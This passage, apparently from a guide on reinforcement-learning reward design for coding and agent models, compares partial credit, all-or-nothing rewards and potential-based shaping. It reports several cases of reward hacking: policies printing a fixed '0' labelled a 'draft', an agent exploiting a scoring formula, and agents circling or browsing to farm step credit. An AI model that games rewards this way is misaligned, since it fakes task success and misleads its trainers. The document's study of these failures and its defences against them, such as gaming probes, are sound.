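A natural form of partial credit for a computer program is the share of unit tests it passes. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeRPO* that this share gives too much credit for easy tests. They estimate each test's pass rate ρ from the policy's current attempts at the problem and weight the test by exp(−2ρ). A test with a 10% pass rate gets a weight of 0.82, and one with a 90% pass rate gets 0.17.

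Even with difficulty weights, many easy tests can together outweigh a hard one. Suppose a problem has nine tests with a 90% pass rate and one with a 10% pass rate. The nine easy tests are worth 1.49 in total, and the hard one is worth 0.82. VeRPO therefore divides each weight by a measure of how many tests have similar pass rates, here nine for each easy test and one for the hard test. The easy tests are then worth 0.17 in total, and the hard one is still worth 0.82. This also reduces double counting when several tests check nearly the same thing.

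Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in up to four attempts, with test results after each one. They added the advantage from partial credit to an advantage for passing every test by the end. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two of the benchmarks, with the whole-task reward present throughout:

| Partial credit | Codeforces | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.68 | 44.25 |
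| Share of tests passed | 35.75 | 44.34 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.11 | 43.15 |
| Difficulty weights, corrected for similar tests | 40.44 | 45.69 |

Difficulty weights alone did worse than the plain share on all five benchmarks in the comparison. The improvement over the plain share came from adding the correction for similar tests. Removing the whole-task reward from the full method lowered the Codeforces score to 37.62, so rewarding complete solutions still helped.

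A low pass rate can also mean that the test is wrong. If a test accepts only programs with a particular bug, few attempts will pass it and VeRPO will weight it heavily. An evaluator should therefore inspect the tests with the lowest pass rates before giving them large weights in a reward, especially any that otherwise correct programs fail.

### Should informative steps count for more?

A step can be important without being informative. Suppose 99% of pipeline runs leave the undamaged sales records alone. Checking this usually does almost nothing to show which run is better, so a system that chooses criteria by Fisher information would tend to skip it. If the policy then started deleting undamaged records, the reward might not reflect it. Grading the criterion every time avoids this problem. RRT's estimate would react strongly to a violation, because an unexpected failure counts for much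 more than an expected pass. When an answer has a 90% chance of meeting a criterion, a failure pulls the estimate nine times as hard as a pass.

Conversely, if strong runs usually end with a neatly formatted report, formatting may discriminate well between good and bad runs even though the company hardly cares about it. If formatting then earns a large reward, the policy can learn to format well without learning anything else, and formatting no longer distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

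The available results are mixed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* also compares two methods that adjust weights during training. DIVA weights each criterion by how much its verdicts vary between the current answers. POW3R starts from the assigned points and adjusts them within limits, based on the same kind of variation. On the share of available points earned, which reflects the importance the rubric's writers intended, DIVA scored 73.1, the plain weighted sum 73.8, POW3R 74.7 and RRT 75.5. RRT scored highest even though its reward ignores the assigned points, so informativeness can be a good guide for training. But with one run per method, the differences are too small to establish which method is best.

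Statistical weights are easier to justify when they are fitted to a judgement of what matters. The early medical licensing simulations chose the weights that best reproduced experts' ratings of whole performances. RRT's discrimination values instead reflect how closely a criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric, so a vital criterion that measures something different can get a low value.

Importance should therefore determine the reported score and the gates, and the grader should check essential steps on every run. Informativeness is better for choosing which of the remaining checks are worth paying for and for breaking ties between runs with the same importance-based score. In the pipeline, a program would always check the repair and look for deleted records, while Fisher information could help choose which details of the written report an expensive AI grader should read.

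## Deciding whether unfinished work should be rewarded

An evaluator can publish a partial score beside a completion rate, but a training reward is a single number, so someone has to decide whether a run that fails the task should earn anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible because they give the algorithm a direction to improve in. But *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains reasoning models to program, uses an all-or-nothing reward.

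### Groups that teach nothing

Under GRPO, a group in which every run gets the same reward teaches the policy nothing. Suppose a policy completes a task with probability p and makes G independent runs. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and under an all-or-nothing reward those groups are wasted:

| Chance of success | 8 runs per group | 16 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
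| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups waste a smaller share of runs, but at a success rate of 1%, one success still takes 100 runs on average. With a partial reward, the other 99 also provide some information.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give this argument for rewarding a coding agent by the share of requested checks it passes. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks something that used to work earns 0. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. Its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new software features, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also rose on the other four benchmarks tested. They did not compare this with training on an all-or-nothing reward,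 so the gains may or may not be due to partial credit.

Training can also succeed when a high share of groups is wasted. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi et al., 2025) trained the small model Qwen 3 4B to write Fortran with an all-or-nothing reward, although the untrained model solved the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, about 97% of groups of 32 contain no success. The trained model still reached 15% on a benchmark where the untrained one scored about 0%. GRPO helps because it gives rare successes a large weight. A lone success in a group of G attempts has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 5.6 in a group of 32.

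### How a policy gets stuck halfway

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason not to reward mediocre work. They analyse a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs. Each output has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes it more likely. Training changes the score of output y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. Because the rate depends on probability as well as reward, a common, mediocre output can gain ground faster than a rare, excellent one.

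In one of their examples, the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad outputs with rewards of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best output's rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Because probabilities add up to 1, the mediocre output's faster rise makes the best output less likely at first. By the time the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy rarely produces anything else to learn from.

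Cutting the mediocre output's reward to −1 lowers the average to −0.9. The best output's score now rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre output's score falls. Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding the mediocre output can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes that training on one output doesn't directly change the scores of the others, but in a language model it usually does. Shang and colleagues show that when the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, the mediocre one doesn't necessarily hinder learning the best one, but when their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best one. So it matters a lot whether the unfinished work is a step toward the finished work. For example, diagnosing the fault in the pipeline is part of repairing it, while writing a neat report is not.

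### Pairs of instructions

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, using 4,000 ordinary user requests with the same two extra instructions added to each. One reward gave 0.5 for each of these instructions the response followed, and the other gave credit only if it followed both.

In one pair of instructions, the policy had to start its response with a verb and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. It learned only the first, much easier instruction from partial rewards, but could learn both from all-or-nothing rewards. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The untrained model followed these two instructions about equally often, and both types of reward worked. Tests with a Llama model and an OLMo model gave similar results.

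On the unequal pair, though, all-or-nothing rewards taught both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether the policy happened to produce enough full successes early on. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed. A team that can afford three independent runs would have about a 7 in 8 chance of at least one success, but a team that can afford only one might prefer to be sure of teaching the easier instruction.

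Two further pairs didn't fit this pattern. One asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, and the other asked for an opening verb and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. In each pair, the model initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, yet it learned both quickly with partial rewards. All-or-nothing rewards worked on one pair and failed on the other. A gap in initial success rates is therefore a warning sign that a policy may get stuck, but it doesn't reliably predict that it will. Shang and colleagues also selected the reported pairs as representative examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often policies get stuck.

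### Points for printing "0"

Partial credit causes a different problem when a policy can earn it without attempting the task. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried assigning a reward of 0.2 to Lua programs that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. Many of the programs they inspected printed a fixed string such as "0" without any code to solve the problem, often with a claim that this was a "draft" answer.

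The table gives the percentage of problems solved, counting only programs that passed every test:

| Reward for a program that runs but is wrong | Ag-LiveCodeBench-X | Held-out training-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| 0.2, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| 0.2, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The untrained model scored 11 on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, so even the models trained with the flawed reward learned a good deal of Lua. Two other all-or-nothing runs, on an earlier version of the training data, scored 19.87 and 21.58, so chance could explain much of the gap on that benchmark. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, and together with the fixed strings it is convincing evidence against this reward.

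A little arithmetic shows why the shortcut pays. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and crashes with probability e, and a wrong answer earns c. An honest attempt earns s + c(1 − s − e) on average, and a fixed string earns c every time. The fixed string pays better whenever

s(1 − c) < ce

With c = 0.2 and a 40% chance of crashing, honest attempts earn more reward on average only if they succeed more than 10% of the time. A policy that is still learning the language crashes often and seldom succeeds.

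Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use an even more generous scale. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, which rises to 0.4 if it runs and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. They reward output because about a quarter of the failed programs in their benchmark printed nothing, but a program that just prints "0" would earn 0.6. Their best policy passed at least one test on only one of 20 problems, and they didn't train with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether the partial credit helped.

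### Credit for each stage of an experiment

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, had more success with partial credit. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, writes programs for data science competitions. Each program has to import its libraries, load the data, build a model, train it and run it on the test data. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each stage it reaches adds 0.1. A program that produces a valid submission receives its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

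A frozen copy of the original model, separate from the policy being trained, adds print statements to the agent's program. Pattern matching on their output then checks that each stage ran. If the policy wrote the statements itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

On the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues show the comparison, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with stage credit than with a reward for final results alone. Without stage credit, training more often failed to produce any valid submission. Withholding it also did not prevent reward hacking. In a task about finding the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the agent rewarded only for final results skipped machine learning and wrote a direct search based on the scoring formula.

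The credit should also be too small for an unfinished program to outscore a finished one. Here, a program that completes all five stages but produces no valid submission earns −9.5, far below any ordinary valid score. With GRPO, three unfinished runs at −9.9, −9.8 and −9.7 and one finished run at 0.6 would have advantages of −0.60, −0.58, −0.56 and 1.73. Once any run in the group finishes, the number of stages the others completed has little effect on their advantages.

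Yang and colleagues used PPO, however, and GRPO would weaken this protection. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with no finished run and rewards of −9.9, −9.8, −9.7 and −9.6 gets the same advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Unless the algorithm skips that division, keeping partial credit small does little to stop the policy from converging on unfinished work when most groups contain no success.

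### Switching from partial to full credit

Partial credit may be most useful early in training, when full successes are scarce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared an all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. RLOO in the table is an algorithm like GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved on a single attempt and by at least one of 16 attempts:

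| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

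In the first setting, the partial reward led early in training but then lost its lead. Training with it for 256 updates and then with the all-or-nothing reward for 512 gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every run in a group had failed and measured how one update changed the probability of a known correct solution. The probability barely changed, with some runs in a group raising it and others lowering it. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it earned a higher reward than a program with the right method and a small bug. An AI judge sorted the failed programs into those close to a correct solution and those with the wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 problems, and in 36.5% of these, the best program with a wrong approach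 passed more tests than the best nearly correct one.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got a very different result on problems that the model couldn't solve before training, even with 128 attempts at each. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to write programs in a language that Sun and colleagues had created, to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement. When the reward was the share of tests passed, that share rose for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

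After the switch to the all-or-nothing reward at that point, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The partial reward had made full success just common enough for the model to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. A 100-update warm-up with the partial reward also made training faster and steadier on another family of problems, which the untrained model occasionally solved.

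The two studies are compatible if a warm-up mainly helps when full successes are almost absent. On Li and colleagues' problems, full successes were common enough for learning from the all-or-nothing reward, so a faster start made no difference by the end. A warm-up can also fail on hard problems. On a harder family of robot puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that the share of tests passed rose modestly but full success stayed at zero.

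### Choosing a reward

Before deciding whether to give partial credit, a team should estimate the chance of full success for each task, not just the average. If half the tasks have a 10% success rate and the other half 0%, the average is 5%, but 72% of groups of eight attempts are wasted because every attempt fails, compared with 66% if every task had a 5% success rate. Small pilots can also mislead, since an agent with a 4% success rate has a 7% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

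The team should then measure how often the policy passes each part, and ask whether the easy parts are needed for the hard ones. Together with the success rate, this suggests a starting point. The cutoffs are rough:

| Chance of full success | Easy parts lead to the hard ones | Easy parts are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing |
| 1–10% | Partial, then all-or-nothing | All-or-nothing, with several training runs if possible |
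| Near zero | Partial, then all-or-nothing | Easier versions of the task, or credit only for the hard parts |

Before awarding partial credit, the team should grade a few runs that don't attempt the task, such as an empty file, a fixed answer, and a list of every possible answer. If one of them scores about as high as an honest attempt, the team should fix the grader first.

### The pipeline with assumed numbers

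Suppose a pilot of the four-step pipeline task gives these results, where each step requires the one before it:

| Step | Chance of passing once reached | Score | Share of runs ending with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 40% |
| Find the fault | 60% | 0.25 | 54% |
| Repair the records | 10% | 0.50 | 3% |
| Rebuild the tables | 50% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Pass the ledger check | 33% | 1 | 1% |

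Each run has a 1% chance of full success, so an all-or-nothing reward would waste 92% of groups of eight, because all eight runs would fail and get the same score. If each completed step earns a quarter of a point, all eight runs get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups. This comparison overstates the benefit of partial credit, because in about 60% of groups no run gets past the first step, which is finding the fault, and the model can learn only that step from those groups.

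The steps differ in difficulty, which was the warning sign in the experiment with pairs of instructions. But here the easy step leads to the hard one, so it is reasonable to start with a partial reward. The message to the shops and the written report are easy and separate from the hard step, so they should earn nothing until the records are correct.

Giving credit for the diagnosis could still reward guessing. If the same loading script is to blame in 60% of the training tasks, an agent that always blames it would match the current policy's diagnosis score without reading a log. The team should spread the faults evenly over many components and give no credit to a diagnosis that names more than one. They should also test whether empty tables earn credit for the table step.

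The team could then train on partial credit, measure full success every 50 updates or so, and switch to the all-or-nothing reward when full success reaches around 10%. At that point, 19% of groups of 16 would be wasted. Perfect fault-finding alone would only raise full success from 1% to 1.7%, so the team should watch the repair rate. If that rate stays near 10% while fault-finding approaches 100%, more partial credit for finding faults won't help, and the team should add tasks that have fewer damaged records but exercise the same skill. Sun and colleagues tried easier puzzles in place of a warm-up. Practice at matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, which also involve patterns, but equally difficult practice at treating colours as binary numbers did not.

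## Placing rewards within a run

A team that rewards unfinished work can add up the credit at the end of a run, so that every action shares one number, or give credit as soon as the agent completes a step. Immediate credit gives the training algorithm information about which actions earned it. However, an agent that can undo a step can also repeat it and receive the credit again.

### Farming a step bonus

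Suppose the pipeline agent earns 1 for passing the ledger check and 0.25 every time it completes a step. An honest run that completes all four steps earns 2. Another run finds the fault, then repairs the records ten times, restoring the damaged copy between repairs. It never rebuilds the tables, but it earns 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

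In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the rewards. In one of their tasks, an agent on a grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 points for every move forward, so 50 moves added up to a whole point. The agent walked in circles and collected a high reward, but it solved the task only about 5% of the time.

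A short training run can catch this. Wang and colleagues briefly trained an agent on each reward function and raised an alarm if the average reward exceeded 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. The language model then revised the function. Success on the key-and-door task averaged 58.3% when the model wrote the reward once and 97.6% when it could revise it, although the revising model also had a list of common mistakes to avoid. With that list and the trial results but no specific alarms, success was 87.6%. The alarm can also be wrong. On another task, success was 71% with this alarm and 100% without it, over three training runs each, apparently because the alarm led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

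Rewarding each step only once per run stops the agent from repeating steps for reward, but it can still change which runs get the highest total. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves that a bonus for an action that tends to be useful can also do this. Suppose an agent's work scores 0.90 if it submits immediately and 0.85 if it first spends part of its budget on an unnecessary check. A bonus of 0.10 for checking raises the second total to 0.95, so training favours the worse choice.

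### Paying for changes in progress

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s of the work a potential, Φ(s), which says how far along the work is. When an action takes the work from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and the added reward is the change in potential, which is negative when the agent undoes earlier progress.

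Now add up the payments over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, they are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

and so on. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 in every state where a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the run started. The extra rewards therefore shift the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Yi and Song give a proof for runs with a limited number of steps.

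The condition covers every way a run can end, including a wrong submission and running out of time. An agent that has reached a potential of 0.75 when time runs out has 0.75 deducted from its reward. The table shows this for three pipeline runs, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to the share of steps completed. Each total includes 1 for passing the ledger check.

| Run | 0.25 per completed step | Change in Φ, with Φ = 0 at the end | Change in Φ, final value kept |
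|---|---|---|---|
| Completes all four steps | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Completes three, fails the ledger check | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the fault, repairs the records ten times | 2.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rewarding changes in value prevents the agent from gaining by making repeated repairs, whether or not it keeps the final value. However, only the version in which the value ends at 0 preserves the original reward.

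The γ in the formula also matters. With γ = 0.9, repairing the records gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.20, and undoing the repair gives 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.275. After discounting the second reward, the loop's total is 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.275 = −0.0475. If the designer left γ out of the formula and used the plain difference, the total would be 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025, a small gain that the agent could collect repeatedly.

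If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit has to come from timing. The repair is rewarded when it happens, perhaps a hundred actions before the run ends. An algorithm that assigns credit to each turn can use this timing, but plain GRPO can't, because it first sums the rewards over each run, and the shaping rewards have the same sum for every run that starts from the same state.

### What could serve as the potential

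A count of completed steps is the obvious candidate. The grader then has to check the work after every turn, which usually requires a fast program. The count also has to fall when the agent undoes a step, so it should record whether the sales records are correct now, not whether the agent ever repaired them. Finally, a step should count only while the steps it depends on are also complete. Otherwise, early rewards encourage the agent to build tables from bad records, even if the cancellation protects the best policy in the long run.

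An ability estimate can't serve as the potential unchanged, because it describes the agent rather than the work, and the usual measurement models assume that ability stays the same throughout a run. The quality estimate in Rubric Response Theory comes closer because it describes one answer. The designer would have to recalculate it from the current state after every turn and keep the difficulties fixed for the whole run, or the terms would no longer cancel. The designer would also have to set the final value to 0, since the scale has no natural zero.

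A measurement model could contribute more by predicting the chance of full success. Under the pilot numbers assumed earlier for the pipeline, this chance is 1% at the start, 1.7% once the agent has found the fault, 17% once it has repaired the records and 33% once it has rebuilt the tables. If this chance is used as the potential, the reward is less than 0.01 for finding the fault, about 0.15 for repairing the records and about 0.16 for rebuilding the tables. A count of steps would give 0.25 for each. Rewarding increases in the chance of success therefore gives almost nothing for an early step that leaves the hard part undone. A sequential model fitted to recent runs could estimate the chances, but the estimates would need updating as the policy improves, and they will be rough for a long time when only one run in a hundred succeeds.

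### Progress measured against a hidden answer

In *TEV* (October 2026), Hu, Pramanick and colleagues use a potential in training and deliberately break the condition about final states. They built 1,170 long command-line tasks in which a program can measure progress exactly. In one task, which is close to the pipeline, the agent has to build a clean database from six months of messy retail data.

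The program that generates a task first creates a complete and correct world, such as all the customers, products and transactions of a retailer, and plans which records to damage and how. It also defines the stages of the work and their dependencies. Then it writes the world to ordinary files, checks that it can recover the world from them, and applies the planned damage. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. Because the generator has the correct state after every stage, it can grade a half-built database as precisely as a finished one, without human labels or an AI grader.

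The potential is a weighted sum of checks on the agent's files:

Φ = w₁c₁ + … + w_n c_n

The weights add up to 1, and cᵢ, the credited score on check i, is the lowest score among that check and everything it depends on. If the repaired records score 0.9 and the tables built from them score 1.0, the tables are credited with 0.9. If the records score 0, the tables get no credit. This is prerequisite gating with a minimum in place of multiplication. A program grades the files by comparing them with a known answer; such a strict rule would be risky with an unreliable grader.

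After every turn, the agent earns 0.25 times the change in potential. The untouched files have a potential of 0, so the changes over a run add up to 0.25 times the final potential, and the reward for the run is

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 × Φ(final)

where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise. A passing run earns 1.25 and a failing run at most 0.25. The 0.25 also goes to a run that completes the database but uses up its text allowance before submitting. Hu and colleagues used the factor 0.25 in every run and did not tune it.

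### Why TEV gives up the guarantee

Setting the final potential to 0 would give every failing run the same total, and the model would again learn nothing from groups without a success. Hu and colleagues checked how much difference this makes on 24 groups of eight runs at the retail task, half from an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half from a trained one. None of the 192 runs earned the reward for passing, but the potential varied within every group. Runs tended to stop at the same few levels, such as 0.26, where every table was partly loaded, and 0.69, where the database's structure and main sales table were complete.

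The drawback is that the average reward can be higher for a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose policy A never passes but always gets nearly everything right, so it averages almost 0.25. Policy B passes 15% of the time and gets nothing right otherwise, so it averages 0.15 × 1.25 ≈ 0.19. A has the higher average, though most people would rather have B. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, and that any passing run gets a higher reward than any failing one.

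The bound is somewhat reassuring, but a 20-point gap is large when most policies start near zero. A small factor gives no protection in groups without a success if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as with the small credit for each stage of a data science program. Hu and colleagues consider their reward safe in those groups only because the potential measures exact progress towards the correct world. A looser measure, such as a grader's impression of progress, wouldn't justify the same choice.

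### Safeguards before training

A task enters the training set only if it passes eight automatic tests, and three of them protect the potential directly.

The first concerns cheating. The designers wrote 14 gaming probes, outputs meant to earn credit without doing the work, such as an empty file, a minimal file in the right format, a copy of the input or an answer memorised from another version of the task. Every probe must score 0 with both the strict checker and the progress scorer. This check would catch the fixed string "0", which earned partial credit in the Lua experiment, before training began.

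The progress score must also rise steadily to 1 along a reference solution, lie strictly between 0 and 1 when the work is partly correct, and fall when something destroys completed work. The progress scorer, the strict checker and two reference solvers may not share any code, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over into another.

Other tests cover the task itself. The two solvers must produce identical files, because differences suggest the instructions are ambiguous. Another test uses a program to spoil the part of the work that a score is supposed to measure, and the score must then drop. Evaluators could use this last test with almost any rubric.

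A training algorithm may still find a trick that isn't among the 14. But an agent earns credit only by writing files that match a hidden correct world, which leaves much less room for tricks than a grader that reads a report.

### What the TEV experiments found

To isolate the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 264 of the easiest tasks with different rewards. They then tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five runs per task:

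| Training reward | Mean score | Share of runs that solved the task | Share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Change in progress, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Change in progress, one average for all turns | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Level of progress | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

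Training on the final result alone produced no measurable improvement. The full method raised the mean score by 0.04 and the best-of-five solve rate from 0.06 to 0.11, which is two solved tasks out of 18 instead of one. All the training runs used the same random seed, so how much the results vary by chance is unknown. The difference in compute is easier to trust. A training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with the full method and 16.7 with the final-result reward, probably because the algorithm discards groups with identical rewards and has to generate new ones.

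For each turn, the full method compares the reward an agent earns from that turn onwards with the reward earned from the same turn onwards in the other runs of the group. If every turn were compared with one average for the whole run, late turns would look bad just because little reward is left to collect. In this experiment, the agent solved two tasks with the turn-by-turn comparison and one without it.

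The variant in the last row of the table rewards the level of progress at every turn instead of the change in progress. An agent that has reached 0.75 and rereads files for ten more turns gets credit of 0.75 for each of those turns, whereas rewarding changes would give it nothing. Runs became longer under this variant, and more of them used up their text allowance before submitting. The mean score was as high as with the full method, so the agents did the work about as well but seldom finished. The variant also used γ = 0, so an action got no credit for progress it made possible later. The experiment can't show which of these two differences from the full method caused the problems.

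The same recipe raised the best-of-five solve rate of the larger Qwen3.8-27B from 0.17 to 0.28, or from three tasks to five. On 18 harder tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its single-attempt success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.10. These comparisons are with the untrained model, so they show that the whole recipe works but not how much the progress reward contributed.

### Milestones without an answer key

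Most tasks have no hidden correct world behind them, and researchers have tried several substitutes.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses signals the environment already provides. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, reports when the agent has picked up or heated an object. The paper's method, BEACON, cuts each run into segments at these milestones. An action earns the milestone's reward multiplied by 0.95 once for every turn between it and the milestone, so an action ten turns earlier earns about 60% of the reward. Actions after the last completed milestone earn nothing. BEACON then compares each action's reward with the average per action among runs that completed the same milestone, so a mistake late in the run doesn't count against good early actions.

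With plain GRPO, 39% to 47% of training runs completed at least one milestone but then failed, and received no reward. BEACON raised success on the longest chores from 53.5% to 92.9% and on the shortest from 76.7% to 96.8%. The milestones in these chores are mostly parts of the job itself, which suits partial credit. However, BEACON gives bonuses for milestones instead of rewarding changes in a potential, so the old loophole of repeating a step to collect more reward would return if its detector fired again whenever the agent put an object down and picked it back up.

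*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from the results of the runs. It merges all runs at a task into one map of the states the agents visited. A state is a good candidate for a milestone if runs that pass through it succeed unusually often. For example, if half of all runs succeed but three of the four runs through a particular state do, its lead is 25 points. A state counts as a trap if no successful run visits it and either several failed runs do or one failed run keeps returning to it.

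An action then earns credit for moving closer to a milestone and loses credit for moving closer to a trap. It loses no credit for moving away from a milestone, so the rewards don't cancel, and Qian and colleagues say that their rule doesn't preserve the best policy. In principle, the rule has the same flaw as the first bicycle reward. The trap penalty should discourage some circling, but not circling through states that successful runs also visit. Successful runs pass through many states that have nothing to do with their success, so the method also checks whether an action led to success more often than the other actions agents took from the same state.

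### Asking whether a step helped

Another substitute is to ask a model about each step. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For every step, they ask whether it made progress towards completing the task, considering everything that came before. The credit for the step is

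(p − μ) / σ

where p is the model's probability of "yes", and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a step that gets 0.7 receives a credit of 1. The training algorithm adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The credit isn't a change in potential, and Fan and colleagues point out that it can alter what the policy eventually learns.

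They also report two cases in which step credit went wrong. In one, they replaced the model with a rule that gave 1 to every valid step that had some effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all others. The ALFWorld agent began to look around, examine objects and check its inventory more often, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. After 60 training iterations it succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 32.0% for plain GRPO and 71.1% with the model's answers. Each figure comes from one training run.

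The other case occurred on WebShop, even with the model's answers. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the model gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Training on those scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less, though it can succeed only by buying something. The model's answers were reasonable, but the purchases should not have been compared with searches. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. The credits for each kind then add up to zero, so no kind of action gains credit overall.

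### Process reward models

A chain of reasoning has no database that a program can inspect between steps, so a model, called a process reward model, usually has to score the steps. The 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues used one on grade-school mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a large set of solutions in which people had marked every step. Human marks are expensive, and later that year *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with an estimate. A model writes several continuations from each step, and the step's score depends on how many reach the right answer.

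Human labels mark whether a step is correct, while labels from continuations measure the chance of success from that point. A correct step can get a low score from continuations if the rest of the problem is hard, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model tends to correct the mistake later. The chance of success would make a sensible potential function, but training should then reward the change in that chance at each step rather than its level.

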